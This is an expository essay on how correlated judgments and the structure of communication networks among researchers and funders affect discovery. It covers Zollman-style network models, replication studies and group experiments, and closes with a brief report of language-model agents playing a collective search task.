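The cost of similarity can be calculated for any number of projects. Suppose that a field runs $n$ projects and that the value of each follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each pair has the same correlation $r$, because part of every result depends on something they share, such as an untested assumption. The value of project $i$ is then

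$$X_i = \mu + \sigma\left(\sqrt{r}\,Z + \sqrt{1-r}\,E_i\right)$$

where $Z$ is the shared part and $E_i$ belongs to that project alone. Both are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since $Z$ raises or lowers every project equally, it never changes which one is best, and it averages zero. Only the separate parts help one project stand out, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i X_i] = \mu + \sigma\sqrt{1-r}\; m_n$$

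Here $m_n$ is the expected best of $n$ independent draws, which is 0.56 for two, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With ten projects and a correlation of 0.5, the expected best is $0.71 \times 1.54 = 1.09$ standard deviations above the mean. Five independent projects would do better, at half the cost. It would take a little over forty projects with a correlation of 0.5 to match ten independent ones.

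The chance that the field produces no useful result also rises. If a useful result has to be at least one standard deviation above the mean, ten independent projects all fall short 18% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, they all fall short 46% of the time, even though each project is as promising as before.

These figures assume a bell curve. When a few successes are worth far more than the rest, the best result will be further above the average than $m_n$ implies, and the loss from a shared cause depends on whether the rare successes also occur together.

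### The average of several correlated judgments

Experts who judge a proposal are also less useful when they make the same mistakes, but the calculation is different because a funder usually averages their scores. Suppose that each of $n$ judges makes an error with variance $\sigma^2$ and that each pair of errors has correlation $r$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

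With $k$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/k$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

$$k = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones. A hundred such judges are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth more than two, because averaging reduces the judges' separate errors but not the error they share. Clemen and Winkler (1985) called limits of this kind "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. The problem is common because experts' opinions are typically highly correlated, as Jacobs (1995) noted in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*.

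| Correlation | Expected best of ten projects, in standard deviations above the mean | Independent projects that would do as well | Independent judges that ten judges are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 8 to 9 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.29 | 6 to 7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 4 to 5 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 2 to 3 | 1.2 |

A small correlation harms a panel of judges much more than a set of projects. At a correlation of 0.1, ten projects still do as well as eight or nine independent ones, but ten judges do only about as well as five. When the correlation is moderate, the projects lose some of their value, while the ten judges provide little more than two or three independent opinions.

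### Similar projects and similar choosers

The formula for the best project uses the correlation between the funded projects' results, while the formula for judges uses the correlation between the judges' errors in assessing projects. Similar judges often choose similar projects, but they don't have to.

A funder who overrates every proposal by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so the error doesn't affect which ones are chosen. But a funder who overrates every proposal that uses brain imaging will fill the portfolio with imaging studies, and any problem with imaging will affect them all. Ten funders who all overrate imaging would do the same.

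A single allocator can avoid funding projects that fail together by deliberately choosing ones that rest on different assumptions. Funders with unrelated tastes can still choose projects that share a weakness. Measuring how often the funders disagree won't reveal it, so someone has to look at what the projects depend on.

### How much better a single allocator has to judge

If a single allocator's picks are more alike than those of independent funders, it can still do better by choosing projects that are better on average. For ten projects, the advantage it needs is

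$$\left(1 - \sqrt{1-r}\right) m_{10}\,\sigma$$

compared with ten independent picks. At a correlation of 0.5 this is about 0.45 standard deviations. To get a sense of the size, suppose that the independent funders choose at random, while the single allocator scores every proposal and funds the top tenth. Its scores would need a correlation of between 0.25 and 0.3 with the projects' true value to make up for the similarity of its picks. Real funders presumably do better than chance, so the single allocator would have to be more accurate than that.

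The advantage a single allocator needs shrinks quickly when independent funders also make similar choices. If their picks have a correlation of 0.3, the allocator needs to be only 0.20 standard deviations better on average. The required advantage grows with the number of projects. An allocator whose picks have a correlation of 0.5 needs an advantage of 0.17 over fully independent picks when there are two projects, and 0.60 when there are thirty. The more projects a field can afford, the more weight it should therefore give to independence relative to good judgment.

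A single allocator might claim better judgment because it can bring all the experts together, but the benefit depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose one reviewer's errors are as large as the real differences between proposals, so the reviewer's scores have a correlation of 0.71 with true quality. Averaging ten such reviewers raises this to 0.95 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.80 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. An allocator that recruits its panel from one school of thought therefore loses most of the advantage of having a panel.

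Better selection can also change how many projects are worth running. In a model by Farrell and colleagues, firms choose among proposals, some of which have no chance of success, and each firm pays for projects as long as one more is worth its cost. Better screening for hopeless proposals always raises the chance that at least one project succeeds, but when the prize is large enough, it also leads firms to run fewer projects in total. A smaller number of approaches is therefore not proof that a field explores worse. But the projects in this model are independent, so screening never makes the surviving projects more alike, as a funder's preference for one method might.

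### Whether centralized communities produce reliable findings

Dasgupta and Maskin treated a repeated discovery as worthless, except as independent confirmation. Repeating an experiment is useful when the first result might be wrong, and more useful if the second team doesn't share the first team's sources of error. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, tested this on a large scale in biomedicine.

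They took 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a gene in human tissue, and compared each with data from LINCS L1000, a program that used robots to measure the effects of thousands of compounds on cells. A claim counted as replicated if the LINCS data showed an effect in the same direction. Overall, 55.6% of the claims replicated, only slightly more than the 50.3% expected by chance. Among effects that were consistent across different conditions in the LINCS data, 60.4% replicated.

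Most claims appeared in only one paper each. To study the communities behind the claims, Danchev and colleagues used 2,493 claims that several papers supported and whose effects were consistent in the robots' experiments. For each claim, they measured how much the supporting papers shared authors, methods and references. They also measured centralization, which is low when every author contributed to about the same number of these papers and high when a few people contributed to most of them.

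The odds that a claim replicated were about a third as high at the most centralized end of the scale as at the least centralized (odds ratio 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.48). Going from the least to the most independent set of authors multiplied the odds by 6.3, and independence of methods had nearly the same effect. These effects overlap, so they can't be added together. When Danchev and colleagues put all the measures into one model, centralization and the amount of support in the literature accounted for most of the effect of the others.

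Among claims with many supporting papers, those from decentralized communities had about a 45% higher predicted probability of replicating than those from centralized ones. A claim with many papers from a centralized community was about as likely to replicate as a claim with only one paper. We would expect this from the formula for correlated judges, because ten papers by the same few people contain much less evidence than ten independent papers. Consistent with this, two papers on the same claim agreed on the direction of the effect 98.9% of the time if they shared an author, and 88.9% of the time if they did not.

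The study doesn't show that centralization caused the failures. Strong effects may be easier for outsiders to find, so reliable claims may attract independent teams. The robots' measurements also contain errors, although these are unlikely to come from the habits of the research groups that made the claims. The study concerns whether a finding is true, but a funder choosing among rival approaches also wants to know which one will lead to the most progress.

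Danchev and colleagues measured centralization among authors, not among funders. A single funder could support independent teams with different methods, and several funders could all support the same star scientist. The results therefore give any funder a reason to have unconnected teams check important claims, but they don't show that the money has to come from different sources. Danchev and colleagues also noted that people who have worked together before spend less effort on coordination and get more done, so a funder who always insists on new teams will probably get fewer findings, though each is more likely to be right.

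## How sparse communication can protect a good option

Researchers can make the same mistake because they trained in the same department or bought the same faulty antibody. Reading one another's results can also lead them to the same mistake, even if every result is honest and every reader interprets it correctly. Economists found this effect in a general model of people who learn from their neighbors, such as farmers deciding whether to plant a new crop.

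*Learning from Neighbors* (Bala and Goyal 1996) models people who repeatedly choose among actions without knowing how good each action's results tend to be. Like the myopic researchers in the bandit simulations, they learn from their own results and their neighbors', and always choose the action that currently looks best. They don't use a neighbor's choices to infer results they can't see, though real people sometimes would.

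Bala and Goyal give an example in which people choose between a familiar action that pays off half the time and a new one that pays off either more or less often. Infinitely many people stand in a line, and each sees the results of the person on either side. All of them start out slightly in favor of the new action, which is better. Bala and Goyal showed that everyone is certain to settle on it eventually. The results of people far apart in the line are independent, so some people never see enough failures to give up on the new action, and the others eventually adopt it because of their successes.

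Bala and Goyal then added a "Royal Family", five people whose results everyone sees. If the new action works 60% of the time, there is a 1% chance that it fails for all five in the first round. Everyone then sees at least five failures and at most three successes. If nobody started out more than 69% confident in the new action, everyone returns to the familiar one. Infinitely many people have just tried the new action, and it worked for most of them, but each person sees only a few of those results. The familiar action provides no information about the new one, so nobody ever tries the new one again.

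A finite group always has some chance of giving up on the better action, because everyone in it may be unlucky at once. When Bala and Goyal simulated people in a circle without a Royal Family, this chance fell quickly as the circle grew.

### One unlucky round in two networks

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, applied the model to science. He began with four medical researchers and a new treatment that may be better or worse than the established one. Call them Ana, Ben, Carol and Dina. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment she or he thinks is better, so only Carol and Dina test the new one. If it is better, a test gives a good result with probability 0.6, and if it is worse, with probability 0.4. After seeing $g$ good results and $b$ bad ones, a researcher's odds that the new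 treatment is better are

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{g-b}$$

Suppose the new treatment is better, but Carol and Dina both get bad results, which happens 16% of the time. If all four researchers share their results, everyone's odds fall by more than half. Their beliefs drop to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and all four now prefer the established treatment. Nobody tests the new one in the second round, so they get no new evidence that could correct the error. Zollman pointed out that Dina would have continued if she had not known about Carol's result, because her own bad result alone would have left her belief at 0.56.

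Now put the researchers in a ring, with Carol and Dina on opposite sides. Ana and Ben sit between them, and each sees both Carol's and Dina's results, but Carol and Dina don't see each other's. The same unlucky first round might then lead to the following:

| Round | Results for the new treatment | Ana | Ben | Carol | Dina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 1 | Carol bad, Dina bad | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
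| 2 | Dina good | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Dina good | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| 4 | Dina good | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 5 | Ben good, Dina good | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

After round 1, only Dina is still testing the new treatment. Her good results win Ben over after round 4, and his first result persuades Carol to return to the new treatment. By the end of round 5, all four prefer the better treatment.

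The ring can recover without a lucky run of five good results. After the bad first round, Dina has at least a one in three chance of never giving up, and if she keeps going, the others will eventually join her. In the fully connected group, the chance of recovery is zero. The ring's advantage depends on the seating, however, because if Carol and Dina had been neighbors, they would have seen each other's bad results and both given up.

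Over all possible runs of luck, the chance that bad results for the better treatment will ever outnumber good ones by $m$ is $(0.4/0.6)^m$. When everyone shares everything, the whole group quits once bad results lead by two, which happens 44% of the time. If Carol and Dina worked in complete isolation, Dina would quit at a lead of two and Carol at a lead of one, and both would quit only 30% of the time. But Ana and Ben would then never hear about the new treatment's success, so the group needs some contact as well as some separation.

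### Reliability and speed in the simulations

Zollman simulated cycles (rings), complete networks and wheels, which are cycles in which one member is also connected to everyone else. He set the new treatment to be better and gave the simulated researchers random starting beliefs. Each run ended when all of them were using the established treatment or all were more than 99.99% sure that the new one was better. He ran each case 10,000 times.

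The cycle was the most reliable at every size he tried, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The size of the gap depends on the settings. When ten researchers each treat 1,000 patients a round and the new treatment works 50.1% of the time instead of 50%, a complete network finds the better treatment in about 89% of runs and a cycle in about 97%. But the complete network is much faster than the cycle, with the wheel again in between. Adding researchers speeds up a complete network but slows cycles and wheels because news has further to travel.

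To find the cause of the difference, Zollman tested every possible network of three to six researchers. Among the six-person networks, the best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and sparser networks did better. Networks in which a researcher's contacts were also linked to one another did worse. Having a few members with many more links than the rest made no difference by itself, so the wheel does worse because of its number of links, not because one researcher is at the center.

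He also compared the complete six-person network with the most reliable one. After disappointing results for the new treatment, about four times as many researchers switched treatments in the complete network. When only one researcher was still testing the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round. Both networks receive one new result in that situation, but researchers in the complete network hold less extreme beliefs, so the result changes more of their minds.

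All the six-person networks found the better treatment in 80% to 90% of runs, but their average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. A small gain in reliability could therefore require many more rounds. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two, while in the five fastest, all or nearly all pairs of members were linked.

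When the established treatment is the better one, every network ends up with it, but sparse networks take longer. This weakens the case for sparse networks in a field where most new ideas are bad. If one new treatment in ten is better, the cycle's advantage of eight percentage points applies to only a tenth of cases, while the delay applies to all of them. Later work also found that the advantage appears only when the better option is hard to identify.

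### Stubborn beliefs

Researchers in Zollman's network simulations all work on the treatment that looks best to them, unlike Kitcher's egoists, who may work on a theory they think is wrong because fewer people will share the credit. The group therefore tries both treatments only when its members disagree. Philosophers call this disagreement "transient diversity" if it lasts long enough for the group to test the options and then gives way to agreement on the best one. Limiting communication can produce it, and so can giving researchers stubborn starting beliefs.

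Stubbornness is easier to describe in a second version of the model, from 2010, in which neither treatment's success rate is known. Weatherall, in *Introduction to Network Epistemology*, explains how researchers in this version represent what they believe. For each treatment they keep two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which act like counts of past successes and failures. They expect the treatment to succeed at a rate of $a/(a+b)$, and after $k$ successes in $n$ new patients, this becomes

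$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

Suppose two researchers both expect a new treatment to work 60% of the time and the old one 50%. The first starts with $a=3$ and $b=2$, and the second with $a=3{,}000$ and $b=2{,}000$. Each then gives the new treatment to 1,000 patients and has 480 successes. The first researcher's estimate falls to 48%, and she goes back to the old treatment. The second researcher's estimate falls only to 58%, so she continues with the new one.

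In simulations with seven researchers, the cycle was again the most reliable network when the starting numbers were small. When they could be as large as about 3,000, the three networks did about equally well. Above that, the order reversed, and the complete network was far ahead. Its members were too stubborn to give up on a treatment after one bad round, but they received so much data that they did not favor the inferior treatment for long.

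Researchers in the cycle had the same stubborn beliefs but saw much less evidence that could change them. In the example above, suppose the new treatment kept succeeding 48% of the time. The stubborn researcher would need nine rounds to abandon it if she and two neighbors were all testing it, but only four if she saw results from seven people. In many of the simulated cycles, the researchers had not agreed on either treatment after 10,000 rounds. Sparse communication or stubbornness alone keeps a disagreement going long enough to be useful, but the two together can make it last almost indefinitely.

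Confirmation bias and distrust between groups also cause lasting disagreement. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) noted that all such causes generally slow agreement. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compared sparse networks with larger communities, stronger starting beliefs, different ways of learning and weak ties between groups. Cutting links was one of several ways to improve accuracy, and the improvements often used a lot of resources.

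### Testing the option that looks worse

A group can permanently abandon the better treatment only because nobody tests the option that looks worse. If researchers occasionally test that option, evidence about both treatments keeps arriving, and Weatherall notes that the group then always reaches the right answer in the end. In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) studied researchers who pick the apparently worse option with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Their "state of nature" is science without institutional control, in which researchers choose $\varepsilon$ for themselves. They concluded that researchers left alone explore too little, and that encouraging unpopular, risky work would sometimes improve the results.

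The reason is a free-rider problem. A researcher who tests the worse-looking option can expect worse results from their own work, while everyone who sees those results benefits from the information. Each researcher would therefore prefer that someone else test it.

Funders who share results can have the same problem. Suppose ten funders each make one grant a year for two years. Grants to approach A succeed 55% of the time. Approach B is equally likely to be good, with an 80% success rate, or poor, with a 10% rate, so a first grant to B succeeds 45% of the time. A funder that tries B in the first year gives up an average of 0.10 useful results that year. If the grant succeeds, all ten can switch to B in the second year, and if it fails, they can all stay with A. Being able to make this choice gives each funder about 0.08 more results on average. The funder that tried B therefore loses about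 0.02 overall, so none of the ten will try it, although the group would gain about 0.68 if one did.

A single allocator making all twenty grants would do best to spend three of them on B in the first year and switch to B if at least two succeeded, for an average gain of about 0.76. Independent funders who cared about the whole field's results could do the same if they agreed on which three should go first. With a ten-year horizon, even a selfish funder would try B if nobody else did, but each would still do slightly better by letting another go first. Free riding is therefore a stronger argument for a single allocator when funders need to show results quickly.

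Keeping the results private would also remove the temptation to free-ride, because a funder could learn about B only by paying for a test. But over a horizon as short as two years, no funder would find the test worthwhile, and over longer periods several would each pay for the same test.

### Sharing data, predictions and verdicts

In Zollman's networks, researchers share only experimental results. Real researchers also tell one another what they expect and which theory they support. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) models these two kinds of message separately. Its simulated researchers consider two theories of burning at once, the phlogiston theory and the oxygen theory. For each theory they have a set of predictions and a degree of support, the probability they give to that theory over its rival. They can share the predictions,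 the support, both or neither.

In one experiment, the oxygen theory was correct. Eight researchers measured only how much gas a burning substance took up, for which both theories initially predicted the same value. Another eight measured the change in the solid's mass, for which the phlogiston theory predicted a loss and the oxygen theory a gain. When the two groups shared only predictions, those measuring gas came to favor phlogiston and those measuring mass favored oxygen. When they also shared their support for the theories, both groups favored oxygen.

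Another experiment began with 24 simulated researchers who had seen evidence for phlogiston. The evidence then changed to favor oxygen, but only four researchers continued to see it clearly, while the other twenty saw it faintly. If the researchers shared their support, the twenty became almost certain of the oxygen theory. If they did not, the twenty were not yet that certain when the simulation ended. Sharing only predictions made those predictions somewhat more accurate, but the researchers moved toward the oxygen theory even more slowly than if they had shared nothing. They moved fastest when they shared both their support and their predictions.

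Fast agreement was an advantage here because the four well-informed researchers were right. If they had been misled, their mistaken view would presumably have spread in the same way. Hallgren and colleagues' experiments can't test the danger that Zollman studied, because the researchers in them received a fixed supply of observations and didn't choose which experiments to do. A theory could therefore lose support without losing its source of evidence.

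The distinction matters for funders because they often exchange verdicts. A program officer may tell a colleague at another foundation that an approach is promising without passing on the data. If five funders do this, they may agree quickly, but none can tell whether their opinions rest on five sets of evidence or on one.

### From researchers to funders

For the points in these networks to represent funders, the models need several additions. One is that funders learn from experiments other people carry out. *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake* (Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers, 2025) extended Zollman's model with a public that follows the science. When nobody was biased, a highly connected scientific network made the public less likely to favor the correct theory. Like this public, funders depend on how researchers communicate, but their grants also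 determine which experiments happen.

Funders also see results late. Zollman's researchers reconsider after every round, while a funder may commit money for three years before anyone can judge the work. This delay can protect a good approach. If Ana, Ben, Carol and Dina shared all their results but had to finish three rounds before changing treatments, they would abandon the better treatment about 32% of the time instead of 44%. But a bad approach would also get three rounds before anyone could stop it. A funder that makes three-year grants also gets only ten rounds in thirty years. The simulated networks needed hundreds of rounds to reach agreement, although their problem was hard and the researchers had to become almost certain.

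Many funders choose people more than experiments, which makes a result harder to interpret, because a project may fail when the approach is wrong or when the team is weak. Suppose half of all teams run their tests so badly that the result is a coin toss, and funders can't tell which ones. The chance of a good result is then 0.55 for a better treatment and 0.45 for a worse one, and it takes two bad results to lower a funder's confidence as much as one did before. Researchers can also change approaches partway through a grant. Even if five funders never speak to one another, the five researchers they support may talk every week, hear about the same bad results and all drop the same approach.

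The links between funders may also matter less than the model implies. All five funders can read published results, whoever paid for the research, so for that evidence they form a complete network even if they never meet. Only unpublished information, such as failed projects and private reports from grantees, stays with one funder. Counting the meetings between funders would therefore make their evidence seem more independent than it is.

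Funders in a field that publishes nearly everything mostly can't get the protection that a ring gave Dina, but they can still be stubborn. A foundation whose charter commits it to one approach for ten years will keep funding that approach even after everyone has read a bad result. In the 2010 simulations, stubborn beliefs worked best when everyone saw all the evidence. Stubbornness helps only if different funders are committed to different approaches and each will give up its approach once the evidence against it is strong enough.

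## How far the sparse-network result holds

Zollman's new treatment was better by only one patient in a thousand (50.1% against 50%), which is very hard to detect. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) tested whether a cycle would still find the better treatment more often than a complete network if the problem were easier. In its simulations, the new treatment's success rate went as high as 70%, each researcher had between 1 and 6,000 patients a round, and groups had 4 to 100 researchers.

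### Easier problems and larger groups

With ten researchers and 1,000 patients each, the cycle's advantage fell from about eight percentage points to less than two when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Adding researchers or giving each one more patients per round also reduced it. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and the cycle found it in all of them, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977. The complete network was never noticeably more accurate than the cycle, but in most settings the cycle was slower and no more accurate.

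A better treatment and more patients help in the same way. If the new treatment succeeds with probability $0.5+\varphi$, a researcher with $n$ patients can expect $n\varphi$ more successes than an even split, while chance typically shifts the count by about $\sqrt{n}/2$. The ratio of signal to noise in one researcher's round is therefore

$$s = 2\varphi\sqrt{n}$$

This ratio is 0.06 in Zollman's setting, 0.63 when the treatment works 51% of the time and 1.6 at 52.5%. A funder can roughly estimate it for a real field. If projects in a better approach succeed 60% of the time instead of 50%, a funder that sees one result a year has a ratio of 0.2, near the difficult end. With sixty results a year, the ratio would be about 1.5, and keeping funders apart would gain almost nothing.

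The size of the group matters for another reason. In a complete network everyone sees the same evidence, so the researcher who starts out most confident in the new treatment is the last to give it up. If her initial belief is $p$ and the treatment really is better, the chance that bad luck ever pushes her belief below one half is at most $(1-p)/p$. Zollman drew the initial beliefs at random between 0 and 1. For a group of $N$ researchers, the limit then averages about

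$$\frac{1}{N-1}$$

This gives an 11% chance of failure for ten researchers and 1% for a hundred, close to the rates in the simulations. A large group is safe mainly because it almost certainly includes someone who is nearly sure of the new treatment. A real field may lack such a person. If a hundred researchers all trained in the same department and none is more than 70% confident, the chance that they all give up on the better treatment can be as high as 43%.

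Large groups did fail often in the simulations in *Group problem solving* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo 2024), probably for this reason. The simulated researchers started with weak opinions, worth no more than eight earlier observations, and tested one patient a round. In groups of 48, an average of about 80% of researchers were on the better treatment after 2,000 rounds, in both a very sparse network and a dense one. In most runs with the sparse network, roughly 80% of the researchers ended up right. With the dense network, everybody was right in about three-quarters of the runs and everybody was wrong in the rest. A funder should worry more about the dense network, because when everybody is wrong, nobody is left to test the better treatment.

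The sparsest network was best only in small groups. With twelve or more researchers, accuracy peaked when about 35% of the possible links existed, because news of good results spread too slowly in sparser networks. When Jonard and colleagues ran the simulation for 10,000 rounds, the best density for the larger groups dropped to around 20%. They also divided 96 researchers into tightly linked clusters and randomly moved some links to join different clusters. Clusters of 12 to 24 researchers did best, with about a tenth of the links moved.

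### Small fields with little data

A 2016 draft by Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner called cutting connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". The published paper concludes more mildly that people should be less confident that the effect matters in real science. Rosenstock and colleagues still accepted that a community needs transient diversity, because this held in every model they discussed, but they objected to getting it by hiding data. Sparse networks help when data are scarce, which is also when ignoring data does the most harm.

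They preferred two other remedies. Some researchers can be stubborn or curious enough to keep testing the approach that looks worse, and the field can demand more data before it accepts or rejects a theory. Both keep a second approach under study while everyone uses all the evidence. A single allocator has no links between funders to cut, but it could get the same effect as stubborn funders by reserving some grants for the approach it currently thinks is worse.

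The cycle's advantage is uncertain even in the conditions that favor it, which are common in preparadigmatic fields. Such a field is often small, produces few results a year and has trouble telling a good approach from a bad one. Frey and Šešelja, in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, report that the advantage failed to appear in some typical cases of difficult research once they made Zollman's assumptions more realistic. So someone who favors separation in a preparadigmatic field can't settle the question just by setting the easy cases aside.

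Slow learning also does the most harm in a difficult field. Suppose that ten researchers each produce one result per three-year grant, and that a good approach gives good results 60% of the time and a bad one 40%. A researcher who starts out undecided needs five more good results than bad ones before she is 88% sure that the approach is good, which takes about 25 results on average. She will wait about eight years if all ten test the approach and share everything, but about 25 years if she sees only her own results and those of two neighbors. A field that has to act within ten years would do better to share its results and pay someone to keep testing the less popular approach.

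### Did one paper stop research on ulcers?

Zollman's main historical example was research on peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. For decades most doctors blamed stomach acid. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, was the major cause. Other researchers had suspected bacteria much earlier. According to the usual account, they gave up after 1954, when a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in the stomach lining. Palmer had used a stain unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. The story fits the model closely because one misleading result reached everyone, and then nobody collected the evidence that would have corrected it.

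In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked whether there was much bacterial research left for Palmer to stop. They searched the medical database PubMed for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers published from 1943 through 1953, and found 162. They then read every passage with a word containing "bacter" or "spiroch" (spirochetes are a kind of spiral bacteria). Only four papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause of ulcers, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. Words containing "acid" appeared in 145 papers.

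A wider search gives a similar result. Of the 2,579 papers on peptic ulcers that PubMed lists for 1943 to 1953, ten matched a search for words beginning with "bacter", and most of them were about something else. Over the next eleven years, 13 of 3,251 matched. The share was 0.4% in both periods, so Palmer's paper caused no visible drop.

Radomski and colleagues described several other reasons for the decline. Early in the century, two researchers each blamed a different bacterium, and others could not reproduce their findings. Surgeons had an operation that reduced stomach acid and seemed to work. During the Second World War, ulcers became common among soldiers, and many doctors attributed them to stress.

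The study covers only English-language literature, and indexing software had classified 80 of the 186 search hits without human review, so the search may have missed some papers on bacteria. The study also can't rule out that earlier failed attempts to reproduce the first findings discouraged everyone who heard about them, as Palmer's paper supposedly did. But this would have happened over decades, alongside several other causes, and would be much weaker evidence for Zollman's mechanism than the original story.

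Replacing the example may be difficult. Radomski and colleagues argued that when scientists reject a good theory too early, they usually split into camps instead of all giving it up. They also pointed out that when more people read a paper, more people might notice a mistake in it. Two researchers had warned about the staining problem in 1940, and Palmer cited their paper. Zollman's simulated researchers can't find errors in this way, because they see only the number of successes in a colleague's experiment.

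### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Experiments with people can test whether communication affects a group's success without relying on a disputed history. In 2012 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which groups with faster communication did better, although an earlier simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman had predicted the opposite for difficult problems. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) describes the 2012 experiment's design and reanalyzes data from 232 of its games.

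In Mason and Watts's experiment, sixteen players searched a hidden landscape for high payoffs. In each of 15 rounds, every player chose a point on a map, learned its payoff, and saw the choices and payoffs of three others. The experiment used eight networks, in which the average number of steps between two players ranged from 2.20 to 3.87. In the reanalysis, each additional step lowered the average payoff by 4.65 points, a difference of almost eight points between the networks with the shortest and longest average paths. The result is less certain if one compares only the eight network averages, since a slope this steep would then arise by chance about 8% of the time.

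Each player had three neighbors in every network, so the experiment varied how quickly news traveled but not how many other players each one heard from. It therefore doesn't directly test Zollman's comparison between a cycle and a complete network.

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, found the opposite. They asked 144 students, in 24 groups of six, to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Certain combinations unlocked a new ingredient, which made better remedies possible. Discoveries followed two paths, and a player who had started on one got higher payoffs by continuing than by starting on the other. To get beyond the third discovery on either path, a player needed the third ingredient from both.

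In half of the groups, all players saw one another's results after each of the 72 trials. Each of the other groups consisted of three pairs. For the first 36 trials, players in these groups saw only their partner's results. After that, individual players visited other pairs for three trials at a time.

| Groups that discovered | Everyone connected | Three pairs with visits |
|---|---|---|
| The third ingredient on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
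| The third ingredient on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

All seven groups that found both ingredients went on to combine them. With twelve groups in each condition, chance would produce a difference this large only about once in 200 experiments. The connected groups did better at first, but players usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so everyone ended up following the same path. These groups reached their best remedy after 35 trials on average and did not improve on it in the remaining 37.

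Separation didn't always produce variety. In three of the five unsuccessful groups, all three pairs happened to take the same path, so they had nothing to combine when the visits began. A funder who separates research teams should therefore check that they start in different directions.

The tasks differed in several ways that help explain the results. Derex and Boyd emphasized that a player in Mason and Watts's game could reach any point on the map in one move, so a group stuck on a mediocre peak could still find a better one by a lucky guess. In their own task, nobody could skip the early steps of a path. They also designed it so that the best remedies required discoveries from both paths, which rewarded groups that had kept working on both. Mason and Watts's game lasted only 15 rounds, and the score averaged all of them, so finding a fairly good point early helped a lot.

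A research field resembles the remedy task if its approaches take years to develop and are more useful together, and the map if a team can easily switch to whatever works elsewhere. A funder could copy the successful design by paying several teams to work apart for the first half of a program and then exchange visitors. A single allocator could arrange this as well as several independent ones, because the teams, not the allocators, need to be separate.

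### What people do with what they see

The best network also depends on how people use one another's results. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, produced both of the conflicting findings in simulations by changing how members copied one another. Networks that spread information quickly did better when members adopted the most common solution among their contacts, and slower networks did better when members copied the most successful person. Copying the most successful person makes a well-connected group converge on one solution very quickly, and a slower network delays this.

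*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) adds a case in which people both copy each other and combine their different skills to find solutions that none of them could find alone. In these simulations, sparse networks did better when people mostly copied, and dense networks did better when they mostly collaborated. A group in a highly connected network could get the advantages of both by collaborating first and copying later. This suggests that a funder worried about imitation doesn't have to discourage meetings between researchers with different expertise.

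Copying can also be good for the person who does it and bad for the group, which is the free-rider problem again. Mason's 2011 talk, *Individual vs. Group Success in Social Networks*, reported that real people playing a game like the one with the map gained by using solutions others had already found, although the group would have done better if they had explored.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed, but some of it favors slower communication. In a data science competition described in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, groups whose networks spread information slowly found better solutions in every trial. *Learning along with others* (2013) reports that as solutions became harder to find, the best networks kept communication local.

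### Sixteen copies of one language model

He and colleagues also gave the map task to groups of 16 language-model agents, all copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The groups used the same eight networks as the human players and played 480 games on 60 new landscapes at three levels of difficulty.

The network made no clear difference at first, because the agents almost always began in the same place. They chose the exact center of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, so they learned nothing new from their neighbors' first results. He and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions, telling each agent to choose its first point at random, which raised the average payoff by 9.4 points. Faster networks now did better than slower ones, as they had with people, but the best and worst of the eight networks differed by less than three points. By the last round there was no measurable difference.

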